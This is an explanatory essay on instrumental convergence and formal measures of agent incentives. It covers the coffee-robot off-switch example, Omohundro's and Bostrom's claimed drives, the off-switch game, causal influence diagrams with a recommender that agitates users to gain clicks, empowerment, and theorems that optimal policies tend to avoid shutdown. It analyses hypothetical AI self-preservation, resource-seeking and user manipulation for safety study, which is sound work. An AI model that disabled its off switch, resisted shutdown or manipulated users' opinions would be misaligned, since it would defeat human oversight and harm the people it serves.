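# Do agents tend to gain control over what matters to their objectives, and does this make them goal-directed?

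## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Staying in operation is the standard example, and gathering resources is another. The thesis comes from work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, where people use it to predict what a machine will do when they do not know its final goal. In principle it applies to anything that pursues an objective, including a firm.

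A robot whose only task is to fetch coffee depends on the kitchen door, the coffee machine, and nobody pressing its off switch along the way. If it can open the door, reserve the machine and keep people away from the switch, it will deliver coffee more often than a robot that can't. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used this robot to argue that a machine with a specific purpose has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. The robot has this incentive even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off.

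The example raises two questions. Do systems with objectives tend to gain this sort of control? And how should the answer affect the way we model them? If the robot blocks its switch, an observer may have learned that it maximises something, that it has a goal in some looser sense, or only that it has a habit that happens to keep the switch out of reach.

An agent is a system that selects actions. A variable is a feature of the world that can take different values, as a door can be open or shut. A variable is objective-relevant if its value affects how well an objective is achieved. An agent has control over a variable if it can make the variable take different values by choosing different actions. It gains control when it acquires this ability, whether by design, habit or luck.

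### Expected utility

An objective marks some outcomes as better than others. A utility function does the same job with numbers: it assigns one to every outcome, higher for better. Since actions seldom guarantee an outcome, decision theorists compare actions by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the act:

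$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Suppose that coffee is worth 10 and no coffee is worth 0. There is one chance in ten that someone switches the robot off on its way, and the robot can cut this to one in a hundred by disabling the switch first. Then:

- Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 9.0
- Disable the switch first: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

An expected utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, so this one disables the switch. The whole gain of 0.9 comes from coffee, and the calculation has no term for survival.

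Philosophers mostly discuss expected utility as a standard for how people should choose. Economists also use it to describe and predict how people do choose, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it gets many real decisions wrong. The question about robots and firms concerns this descriptive use. An expected utility model describes a system as choosing the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. It is one kind of goal-directed model, which is any description that predicts a system's behaviour from an outcome the system is said to pursue. "The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees" is also a goal-directed model, though it contains no probabilities or utilities.

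Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the agent's options just as the agent does. The axioms include that the agent can compare any two options and that its preferences never run in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes a long disagreement over what the function represents. Some hold that it measures something real, such as strength of desire. Others treat it as only a convenient summary of the preferences, and on that view calling the robot a maximiser leaves open what goes on inside it.

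### Where the thesis comes from

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in 2007 and which appeared in conference proceedings early in 2008. Omohundro (2007) held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his view, these drives lead systems to improve themselves, turn their goals into explicit utility functions, protect those functions from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. His running example was a chess robot. In a March 2008 conference talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist unplugging, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources so that it could play more chess.

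The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that several things would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that most people file their tax returns because not filing would interfere with much else they care about, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

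Bostrom also hedged more than Omohundro did. An agent might prefer less knowledge if getting or storing it takes a lot of resources. An agent may have no reason to expand if it lacks an easy way to gather resources, or if equally powerful rivals have already taken everything. His most dramatic prediction, a sphere of colonisation growing at some fraction of the speed of light, concerns a superintelligence with no serious opposition. But he thought that giving such a superintelligence a modest goal would offer little protection. An expected utility maximiser whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on using resources to recount them, so long as nothing else it could do had a higher expected utility.

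### Four claims

In his definition, Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would help them reach their goals. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of reaching many different goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad credits this separation to Gallow, who in *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Gallow adds that the common phrase "will be incentivised" can mean either, so a speaker can defend the reading that is easier to support and then draw conclusions from the other. It is easy to slip from one to the other in a short argument. For example, Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic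 AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that if the goal is good chess, and being off means no chess, then one should try to stay on, but does not mention the downsides of trying.

For questions about control it helps to cut a little finer than Thorstad and Gallow do, into four claims:

- **Usefulness:** control over the variable would help with the objective.
- **Incentive:** once costs and risks are counted, the agent's best available action includes gaining that control. (There are several formal definitions of an incentive, and they differ.)
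- **Attempt:** the system tries to gain it.
- **Success:** the system ends up with it.

Each can be true of the coffee robot while the next is false, and control over the switch isn't always even useful. It adds nothing if nobody in the building ever touches the switch. Control can also stop being useful. In an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued against Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to stay on and its owner can turn it off.

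Now suppose that disabling the switch takes five minutes, and that lukewarm coffee is worth 9 instead of 10. The expected utility of disabling the switch drops to 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, just below the 9.0 for leaving it alone. Control over the switch would still be useful if getting it took no time, but the delay now outweighs the benefit, so there is no incentive to get it. Similarly, Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him pursue his ends, but he is not going to try to become one because he would rather have the time.

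Much of the disagreement in the online exchange is over this step. Russell described a toy decision problem in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky, since they retaliate. Russell answered that this changes the problem, and he was right that the incentive follows mathematically in his own version, where only coffee counts. Zador's objection bears on how often real situations resemble that version, which the mathematics cannot settle.

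An agent can also lose information by gaining control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. Suppose that fetching coffee is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because a doctor may have forbidden it. If the robot disables its off switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it announces its plan and leaves the switch working, a human who knows her own interests will stop it in exactly the bad cases, and the expected value is 7. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone, even though disabling it carries no penalty. This result depends on the human choosing well. If the robot is confident about what is wanted and the human is unreliable, the robot can instead have an incentive to disable the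 switch. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

An agent can have an incentive to do something without trying to do it. With the original figures, 9.9 against 9.0, disabling the switch is the robot's best action as measured by coffee. But if the robot merely repeats a route it learned over thousands of trips on which nobody used the switch, it does not work this out. Bostrom allows for this when he says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons.

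Thorstad describes a different gap. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. If his utility function covers everything he values, he has no incentive to rob the bank, but if an analyst has written down only the goals that money serves, he has an incentive on paper and does not act on it. The second case is the usual one with AI systems, where the written objective may be only part of what shapes the behaviour.

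The robot may try to gain control over whether it stays on and fail, because a steel cover keeps it from jamming the switch or because someone pulls out the battery. A robot can also gain this control without trying to. If it always parks in one corner because the floor is level there, its switch may end up against the wall, where nobody can press it unless the robot moves.

None of the four claims establishes how much control is involved. Thorstad stresses this because warnings about AI catastrophe depend on agents pursuing power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much harder to show than agents sometimes collecting useful things.

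### Why the two questions bear on each other

The usual argument that a system will seek control begins by treating it as a maximiser. Tarsney (2025) defends a version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and makes this assumption openly, calling it "undeniably a substantive assumption". Thorstad likewise observes that many arguments that artificial agents will pursue control because it is useful rest on the assumption that these agents have goals and optimise them, often in something like the expected utility sense. People also reason in the other direction. When a system keeps control of its off switch or accumulates resources, it seems to have a goal, and a maximiser is the most familiar model of a system with a goal. Combining the two arguments is circular, since the system is expected to seek control because it is a maximiser and judged to be a maximiser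 because it seeks control.

Omohundro offered a separate reason for the starting point. In his talk he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person could keep driving from city to city, burning fuel, and never be better off by their own standards. He took the expected utility theorem to show that any agent that does not behave like an expected utility maximiser is open to losses of this kind. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, and so would end up close to a maximiser, which would lead it to protect itself and acquire resources.

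This argument would avoid the circularity if it worked, but it has two weaknesses. First, incoherence may not lead to serious losses. Tarsney doubts that sure losses will push every well-optimised agent to conform to expected utility theory. Bostrom, who largely agrees with Omohundro, remarks that an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may save effort by leaving them alone. Second, the argument assumes goal-directedness from the start. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, and a system that repairs its own preferences because doing so serves its goals is already goal-directed in a fairly strong sense. The argument can therefore show at most that a goal-directed system will come to conform to expected utility theory. It gives no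 reason to think that a particular trained system was goal-directed to begin with.

If an agent gains control as a maximiser would be expected to, that is some evidence that it is a maximiser. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same behaviour would be under rival explanations. Suppose an observer thinks the coffee robot is equally likely to be a maximiser or to run on a fixed routine, and then finds it blocking its switch. If a maximiser would do this nine times in ten and a robot on a fixed routine six times in ten, the probability that the robot is a maximiser rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If a robot on a fixed routine would do it one time in ten, the probability rises to 90 per cent. The rival explanation deserves to be taken seriously for AI systems. Fourie (2025) argues in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that chance combinations of training,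 user inputs and infrastructure can produce behaviour that resembles an instrumental goal but doesn't follow from the end the designers imposed.

Avoiding this circularity requires independent evidence. This must include a record of what systems do, collected without assuming that they maximise anything, and tests of the model on something other than the control it is meant to explain. With the coffee robot, an observer could fix the utilities in advance, make the switch slower to disable so that the value of disabling it falls from 9.9 to 8.91, and watch whether the robot now leaves it alone. A maximiser with those utilities would do so, while a robot running on routine would keep disabling the switch.

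## What it means to have an incentive to control a variable

Disabling the coffee robot's switch keeps the robot on, but if doing so takes five minutes, the coffee also cools. The figures of 9.0 and 8.91 are for whole actions, so they combine these effects. To say that the robot has an incentive to control the switch in particular, an analyst must separate the payoff that comes through the switch from the payoff that comes through the action's other effects.

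*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to determine whether an agent has an incentive to control a variable. Its main safety example is a recommender, an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user. The designers want it to attract clicks by picking posts that suit the user's interests, not by using polarising posts to change the user's opinions and make their clicks more predictable. Whether the recommender has an incentive to change the user's opinions in this way depends on what affects what, so the analysis starts with a causal diagram.

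### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Each node stands for a variable, and each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. There are three types of node:

- **Decision node:** what the agent chooses. For the recommender, this is which posts to show.
- **Utility node:** what the agent is trying to make as large as possible. For the recommender, this is clicks.
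- **Chance node:** any other variable, such as the user's opinions. (The 2021 paper uses the name "structure node".)

The recommender's diagram has these arrows:

- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- original opinions → model of opinions → posts

"Original opinions" are those the user arrives with, and "influenced opinions" are those the user has after seeing the posts. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. The recommender sees a model of the user's opinions but not the opinions themselves.

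The diagram doesn't show how strong each influence is. To calculate anything, an analyst must add a rule for every node except the decision. Each rule gives the node's value in terms of the nodes that point to it and a random background factor. The agent supplies the rule for the decision, called a policy, which turns what it observes into a choice. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

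Suppose there are only two posts. A provoking post agitates the user, and a plain one leaves the user calm. The chance of a click depends on both the post and the user's mood:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain post | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Provoking post | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If each click is worth 1, the plain post earns 0.5 on average and the provoking post earns 0.7, so the best policy is to show the provoking post. Since calm users like it less than the plain one, it seems to earn more by changing the user's mood.

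### Value of control

Decision analysts have long asked what it would be worth to control something that currently depends on chance. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, quote an earlier description of this value as the most a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable in the best way. For a variable $X$, it is:

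$$\text{value of control} = \max_{\pi,\,g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mathcal{U}$ is its total utility, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average when it follows that policy. The rule $g^X$ replaces the ordinary rule for setting $X$ and can use only the inputs that $X$ already had, and $\mathcal{U}_{g^X}$ is the resulting utility. The first term is the highest average utility the agent could get if it chose both its policy and the rule for $X$, while the second is the highest it can get by choosing only its policy. The difference is never negative, because the agent could always keep the ordinary rule.

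Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a coin. A player guesses how a fair coin has landed, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A player who can't see the coin can expect to earn 0.5. A player who controlled the coin could always set it to heads, guess heads and earn 1, so the value of control is 0.5.

A variable can have a high value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. Everitt and colleagues (2019) used the term "intervention incentive" for any positive value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), a team that included Everitt, criticized this definition in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* because it implied that a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. They wanted a definition that covered only what the agent's own decision can affect.

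### The instrumental control incentive

The replacement, which the 2021 paper calls an instrumental control incentive, rests on a comparison between two expected utilities. There is such an incentive on $X$ if:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy. If there are several, the condition must hold for all of them.
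- $o$ is what the agent observes when it decides.
- $d$ is some alternative decision. (The 2020 paper spells out that one such decision is enough.)
- $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$.
- $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ takes that value while the agent still makes its actual decision, with all that decision's other effects in place.

In the recommender example, the optimal policy shows the provoking post, which has a 0.7 chance of a click. Let $d$ be the plain post, which would have left the user calm. If the user saw the provoking post but stayed as calm as under $d$, the chance of a click would be 0.4. Since this differs from 0.7, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's influenced opinion.

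The right comparison is with 0.4, not the plain post's 0.5, because the post itself must stay the same. Switching from the plain post to the provoking one raises the chance of a click by 0.2 overall. The switch directly lowers the chance by 0.1, since a calm user prefers the plain post, but raises it by 0.3 through the change in mood. Statisticians who study causes call the effect through an intermediate variable, here mood, a natural indirect effect.

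The value of control over the same opinion is zero. If the recommender could set the user's mood directly, the most it could gain is an agitated user, which it can already produce by showing the provoking post. Its best result is 0.7 either way. Value of control measures what *extra* control would be worth, so it can be zero when the agent already has all the control it needs.

The user's original opinion can have positive value of control without an instrumental control incentive. Suppose that half of all users arrive bored with the site, stay bored whatever they see, and click with probability 0.1. The recommender cannot tell them apart from the others. Its best policy is still to show the provoking post, which now has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. If the recommender could decide how users felt on arrival, it would make none of them bored and raise its expected utility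 to 0.70, so the value of control over the original opinion is 0.30. But no post can change how a user felt before seeing it. The recommender's choice of post therefore cannot affect utility through the original opinion, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced opinion, no bored users | 0 | Yes (0.70 against 0.40) |
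| Original opinion, half of users bored | 0.30 | No (0.40 against 0.40) |
| Influenced opinion, half of users bored | 0.30 | Yes (0.40 against 0.25) |

In the last row, the recommender has partial control over the influenced opinion. It uses what it has and would benefit from more.

Value of control thus comes close to usefulness, the first of the four claims about control, as applied to control that the agent lacks. The instrumental control incentive is weaker than the second claim, that the agent's best available action includes gaining control, because its formal condition requires only that two numbers differ. For example, the best action for the robot that needs five minutes to disable its switch is to leave the switch alone, which yields 9.0. If the switch were disabled anyway and the robot lost no time, it would expect 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. These numbers differ, so the condition holds for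 the switch even though the robot does not touch it.

This fits how Everitt and colleagues explain their definition. They ask whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its influence on $X$ separately from its decision's other effects. It would matter a good deal to the robot, but the robot cannot disable the switch without the delay. It is therefore worth checking whether the agent's best action gains through $X$ or forgoes a gain. The recommender's best action gets part of its payoff through the user's opinion, while the robot's forgoes the gain from disabling the switch. We therefore have reason to expect only the recommender to influence the variable in its favour.

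### What a path in the diagram can show

Often an analyst knows roughly what influences what but has no reliable numbers. Everitt and colleagues therefore proved two tests that need only the diagram, for problems with a single decision:

- **Value of control** can be positive for $X$ only if a chain of arrows leads from $X$ to a utility node, after removal of useless information links.
- **An instrumental control incentive** on $X$ is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node.

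The reason for the second test is that the two sides of the formula are equal if no chain leads from the decision to $X$, or if none leads from $X$ to utility. In the first case, $X$ would have the same value whatever the agent chose. In the second, a change in $X$ makes no difference to the payoff.

The first test needs the extra step because a chain from $X$ to utility can run through the agent's own decision. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories someone should eat to become fit. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone. A chain of arrows leads from the distance estimate to the recommendation and on to fitness. But the estimate adds no information to the step count, so an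 optimal policy can ignore it. Once the analyst deletes the link from the estimate to the recommendation, no chain from the estimate to fitness remains, and control over the estimate has no value.

In the recommender's diagram, every node except the decision has a chain to clicks, so all of them can have a positive value of control. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a chain that starts from the posts. A designer who wants to remove the incentive to control opinions can try to break that chain, for instance by changing what the recommender is rewarded for.

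Without the required path in the diagram, there is no incentive whatever the numbers are, but finding the path shows only that some set of numbers would produce one. The 2021 paper proves that such numbers exist for the instrumental control incentive by building a simple model for any diagram with a chain from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the chain copies the one before it, and the utility equals the last value copied. The best choice is 1, which earns 1, but the agent would earn 0 if $X$ took the value it would have had under 0. The incentive therefore exists in this model, but the real situation may have quite different rules.

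The two-post example shows that a path in the diagram does not guarantee an incentive. The influenced opinion has a path to clicks and so passes the test for value of control, yet its value of control was exactly zero. The instrumental control incentive would also disappear if mood had no effect on clicking, even if the diagram kept the same nodes and arrows.

In 2019 Everitt and colleagues thought that a proof about a related property of causal diagrams would probably carry over to incentives, which would mean that almost all choices of numbers produce an incentive when the diagram allows one. Five years later Carey still listed this as an open question. Even a positive answer would be less useful than it seems, because the tests don't measure how strong an incentive is, and a difference of one click in a million satisfies the definition as well as a difference of 0.3 does.

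### Side effects and information

An agent can change a variable without benefiting from the change. Suppose users click on the provoking post with probability 0.7 and on the plain one with probability 0.5, whatever their mood. The best policy is still to show the provoking post, and users still end up agitated. But they would have clicked with the same probability if they had stayed calm. Their agitation is therefore a side effect, and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on it.

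Carey defines side effects separately, using the term "impact incentive". There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the change brings in utility. In the diagram, the variable and a utility node must both lie downstream of the decision, but they need not lie on the same chain. A change that brings in no utility may harm a user as much as one that does. Carey notes that a recommender could shift people's preferences just because the persuasive videos are the ones they already wanted to click on.

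Someone who merely watched the recommender would see a provoking post followed by an agitated user, whether the agitation was profitable or incidental. To tell the cases apart, the observer would need to know what happens to clicks when the post is provoking and the user stays calm. (Whether the recommender *intends* the agitation is a further question, with its own formal test.)

Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as its proxy. For example, a recommender might no longer get a payoff from agitating people but still get a large one from the time they spend on the site. If agitated people stay longer, it may choose the same posts as before.

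Wanting to know a variable is different from wanting to control it. The value of information is the extra expected utility an agent would get from observing a variable before it decides. In the coin game this is 0.5, the same as the value of control, but the player gets it by matching the coin instead of setting it. The 2019 paper's fitness example includes variables for which the two come apart:

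- Dirty gym clothes are a sign of physical activity, so it would help the system to observe them. Controlling them would be pointless, since nobody gets fitter by having dirty clothes.
- Once the system knows exactly how the tracker's software works, learning about the tracker's designer adds nothing. A more skilful designer would still have produced a better tracker, so control over the designer's ability would have been valuable.

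Sometimes control is valuable only because it improves information. Updating the tracker's software could make the step count more accurate and so lead to better advice about calories, but forcing the count to show 10,000 every day would be useless. The definition of value of control therefore lets the agent choose a new *rule* for how the variable responds to other things, not just a fixed value.

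### Empowerment

The definitions so far all need a utility node, but empowerment makes no reference to a goal. It measures how much an agent can affect what it later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *Empowerment*. They started from the observation that very different advantages seem to give an agent more options. Money does this for people, and in the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

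Simply counting actions would be misleading, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results at different times. So they borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. They treat the agent's actions as a message sent through the world to its own sensors, and ask how much of the message could get through:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}$$

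$A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is the sensor reading at the end of it. $p(a)$ is the probability of taking sequence $a$, $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability of reading $s$ after that sequence, and $p(s)$ is the overall probability of that reading. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ the agent could use to choose its action sequence.

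Suppose an agent has four actions, and each reliably leads to a different reading. The maximum comes from choosing each action a quarter of the time. Every reading then has an overall probability of 1/4 but is certain given its action, so each of the four terms is ¼ × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = ¼ × 2, and they add up to 2 bits. In general, perfect control over $N$ distinguishable states gives $\log_2 N$ bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026). If two of the four actions led to the same reading, the agent would have three distinguishable outcomes and about 1.58 bits. If all four did, it would have 0 bits.

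If the only sensor of the recommender with two posts and two moods reads the user's mood, its empowerment is 1 bit, whether agitation doubles the number of clicks, halves it or leaves it unchanged. But its incentive to control the user's mood depends entirely on how agitation affects clicks. High empowerment therefore doesn't show which outcome an agent will bring about, or whether it has a reason to prefer any of them.

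Empowerment also ignores effects that the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. By contrast, a creature living in total darkness gains empowerment from being able to produce a flash it can see, even if the flash has no practical use.

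The same authors suggested that empowerment could serve as a universal utility function, helping creatures survive when feedback from evolution is scarce. An agent built to maximise empowerment would seek control for its own sake. But an agent can have high empowerment without being built to maximise it, because empowerment measures what the agent's actions could do, not how it chooses them. Researchers now apply the idea to people as well. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures how much a human can influence events while a robot is also acting, and lets each of the human's actions depend on what has happened so far.

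### When the definitions apply

The tests for value of control and instrumental control incentives assume a single decision, but gaining control often takes several steps. Carey considers a lock with the combination 9, 9, which the agent enters one digit at a time. If the first digit is 9, there is an incentive to control the second, because only another 9 opens the lock. If the agent has already entered 8, there is no such incentive, because no second digit will open the lock. The incentive at one step therefore depends on the policy at the others. The path test can still rule out an incentive at a step, though not establish one. If an analyst treats the other decisions as chance nodes and finds no path, there is no incentive at that step.

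The analyst must also know the causal structure, and it must stay fixed. This is awkward when the worry is that a system will acquire control its designers did not foresee. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues cited a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game makes it run arbitrary code. A diagram based on the game's ordinary rules would have no arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score, so it would show no instrumental control incentive there. Value of control is more useful here because it does not require a path from the decision. It identifies the variables an agent would gain from controlling if the diagram turned out to be missing an arrow.

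Even with the right diagram, the size of an incentive can be hard to measure. The 0.4 figure in the recommender example describes a user who sees the provoking post but has the mood the plain post would have produced. Nobody can show the same user both posts at once and combine the results. Carey concludes that measuring such quantities from realistic data will require either extra assumptions or different definitions. For example, one could study users who stay calm after a provoking post, but one would have to assume that they are otherwise like the users who get upset.

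All these definitions describe optimal policies. The 2019 paper acknowledges that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but justifies it as a limit that systems approach as they become more intelligent. A recommender that has never tried provocative posts may leave its users calm despite the incentive. An agent's behavior also depends on its beliefs, which may be wrong about what causes clicks.

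Whether a system has an incentive to control a variable can also depend on which part of the system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is an agent that maximises reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from its decision to its reward, and the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is that estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect, so the agent has no such incentive. The program behaves the same way in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from its behaviour alone which diagram to use.

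## Theorems on how many objectives favour keeping options open

An instrumental control incentive depends on one agent's utility function, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many utility functions, so proving it requires some way to count them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in certain environments, most objectives make it best to keep options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. Their proof relies only on which situations can lead to which, whereas an earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that utility depends on resources.

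### Markov decision processes

The map is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a problem in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It has five parts:

- **States:** the situations the agent can be in.
- **Actions:** what the agent can do in each state.
- **Transitions:** the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. ("Markov" means that the earlier history makes no further difference.)
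- **Reward function:** a number $R(s)$ for each state $s$, which plays the role of the objective.
- **Discount rate:** a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

An agent that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on collects a total of

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent becomes far-sighted. Its best policy is then the one with the highest average reward per step, and rewards it collects only temporarily stop mattering.

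Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. Suppose an observer finds the coffee robot and knows nothing about its objective. From its dock, the robot can either shut down for good or roll into a corridor that leads to the kitchen and the office. Once it enters either room, it stays there. The observer treats the reward of each state as an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. This includes the off state, since an objective could favour being off.

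A far-sighted robot cares only about where it ends up, which can be off, in the kitchen or in the office. The three outcomes are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best with probability 1/3 and entering the corridor with probability 2/3. If the corridor led to $n$ rooms, entering it would be best with probability $n/(n+1)$, which is 90 per cent for nine rooms.

The robot's preference for the corridor comes entirely from the rooms beyond it. A very short-sighted robot, with $\gamma$ close to 0, compares only the two possible next states, off and corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the tendency disappears.

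The same fraction appears without any probabilities. Take the reward function (1, 0, 0), which gives 1 for being off and 0 for either room. Moving the 1 around gives three versions:

| Off | Kitchen | Office | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Shut down |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Enter corridor |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Enter corridor |

Two of the three favour the corridor. The two actions tie if the 1 goes to the dock or the corridor, because the robot only passes through those places and its long-run average reward is 0. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement of the rewards a permutation. By using permutations, Turner and colleagues can drop the assumption of independent, uniform rewards. They can start from any reward function and count how many of its permutations favour each action.

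### Power as average success

One of their two results is about power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state $s$, they average how well an agent could do from there over many reward functions:

$$\text{power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from $s$ under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

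When the robot is off, it gets the off state's reward at every step, so its power is 1/2, the average of one uniform draw. In the corridor, it can pick the better of two rooms, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two uniform draws.

The corridor's power and its probability of being best are both 2/3 only by coincidence. Power measures how well the agent does on average, not how often an action is best. If every reward were the square of a uniform draw, the corridor's power would fall to 1/2, but its probability of being best would still be 2/3.

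Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. They describe an environment where a state's empowerment keeps switching between two values, depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. But their own measure counts policies the agent could never find. For example, some policy would have a person choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore offer a second version that averages over the best policies the agent knows about.

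Power also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only objective considered is to be off, the off state has the most power. The general result accounts for this by counting permutations again.

### The symmetry condition

Each policy leads to a possible future, described by how much time the agent would spend in each state, with later time discounted. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of certain pairs of states turns every future in the smaller set into a future in the larger one.

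In the paper's main example, an agent can turn left or right, and each side has two rooms. On the right it can stay in either room or move between them. On the left it can stay in one room but must leave the other as soon as it arrives. If each left-hand room swaps labels with a right-hand one, everything the agent can do on the left becomes something it can do on the right. On the right it can also stay in the room that corresponds to the one it must leave on the left.

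With some technical conditions, the results are:

- **On power:** if the futures open from one state contain a copy of those open from another, then at least as many permutations give the first state more power as give it less.
- **On optimal choice:** if the futures open after one action contain a copy of those open after another, then at least as many permutations make the first action best as make the second best.

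The proof of the result on choice works by pairing reward functions. If a reward function makes it better to turn left, swapping the rewards of the matching rooms produces one that makes it better to turn right. Different left-favouring functions produce different right-favouring ones, so left-favouring functions can never outnumber right-favouring ones.

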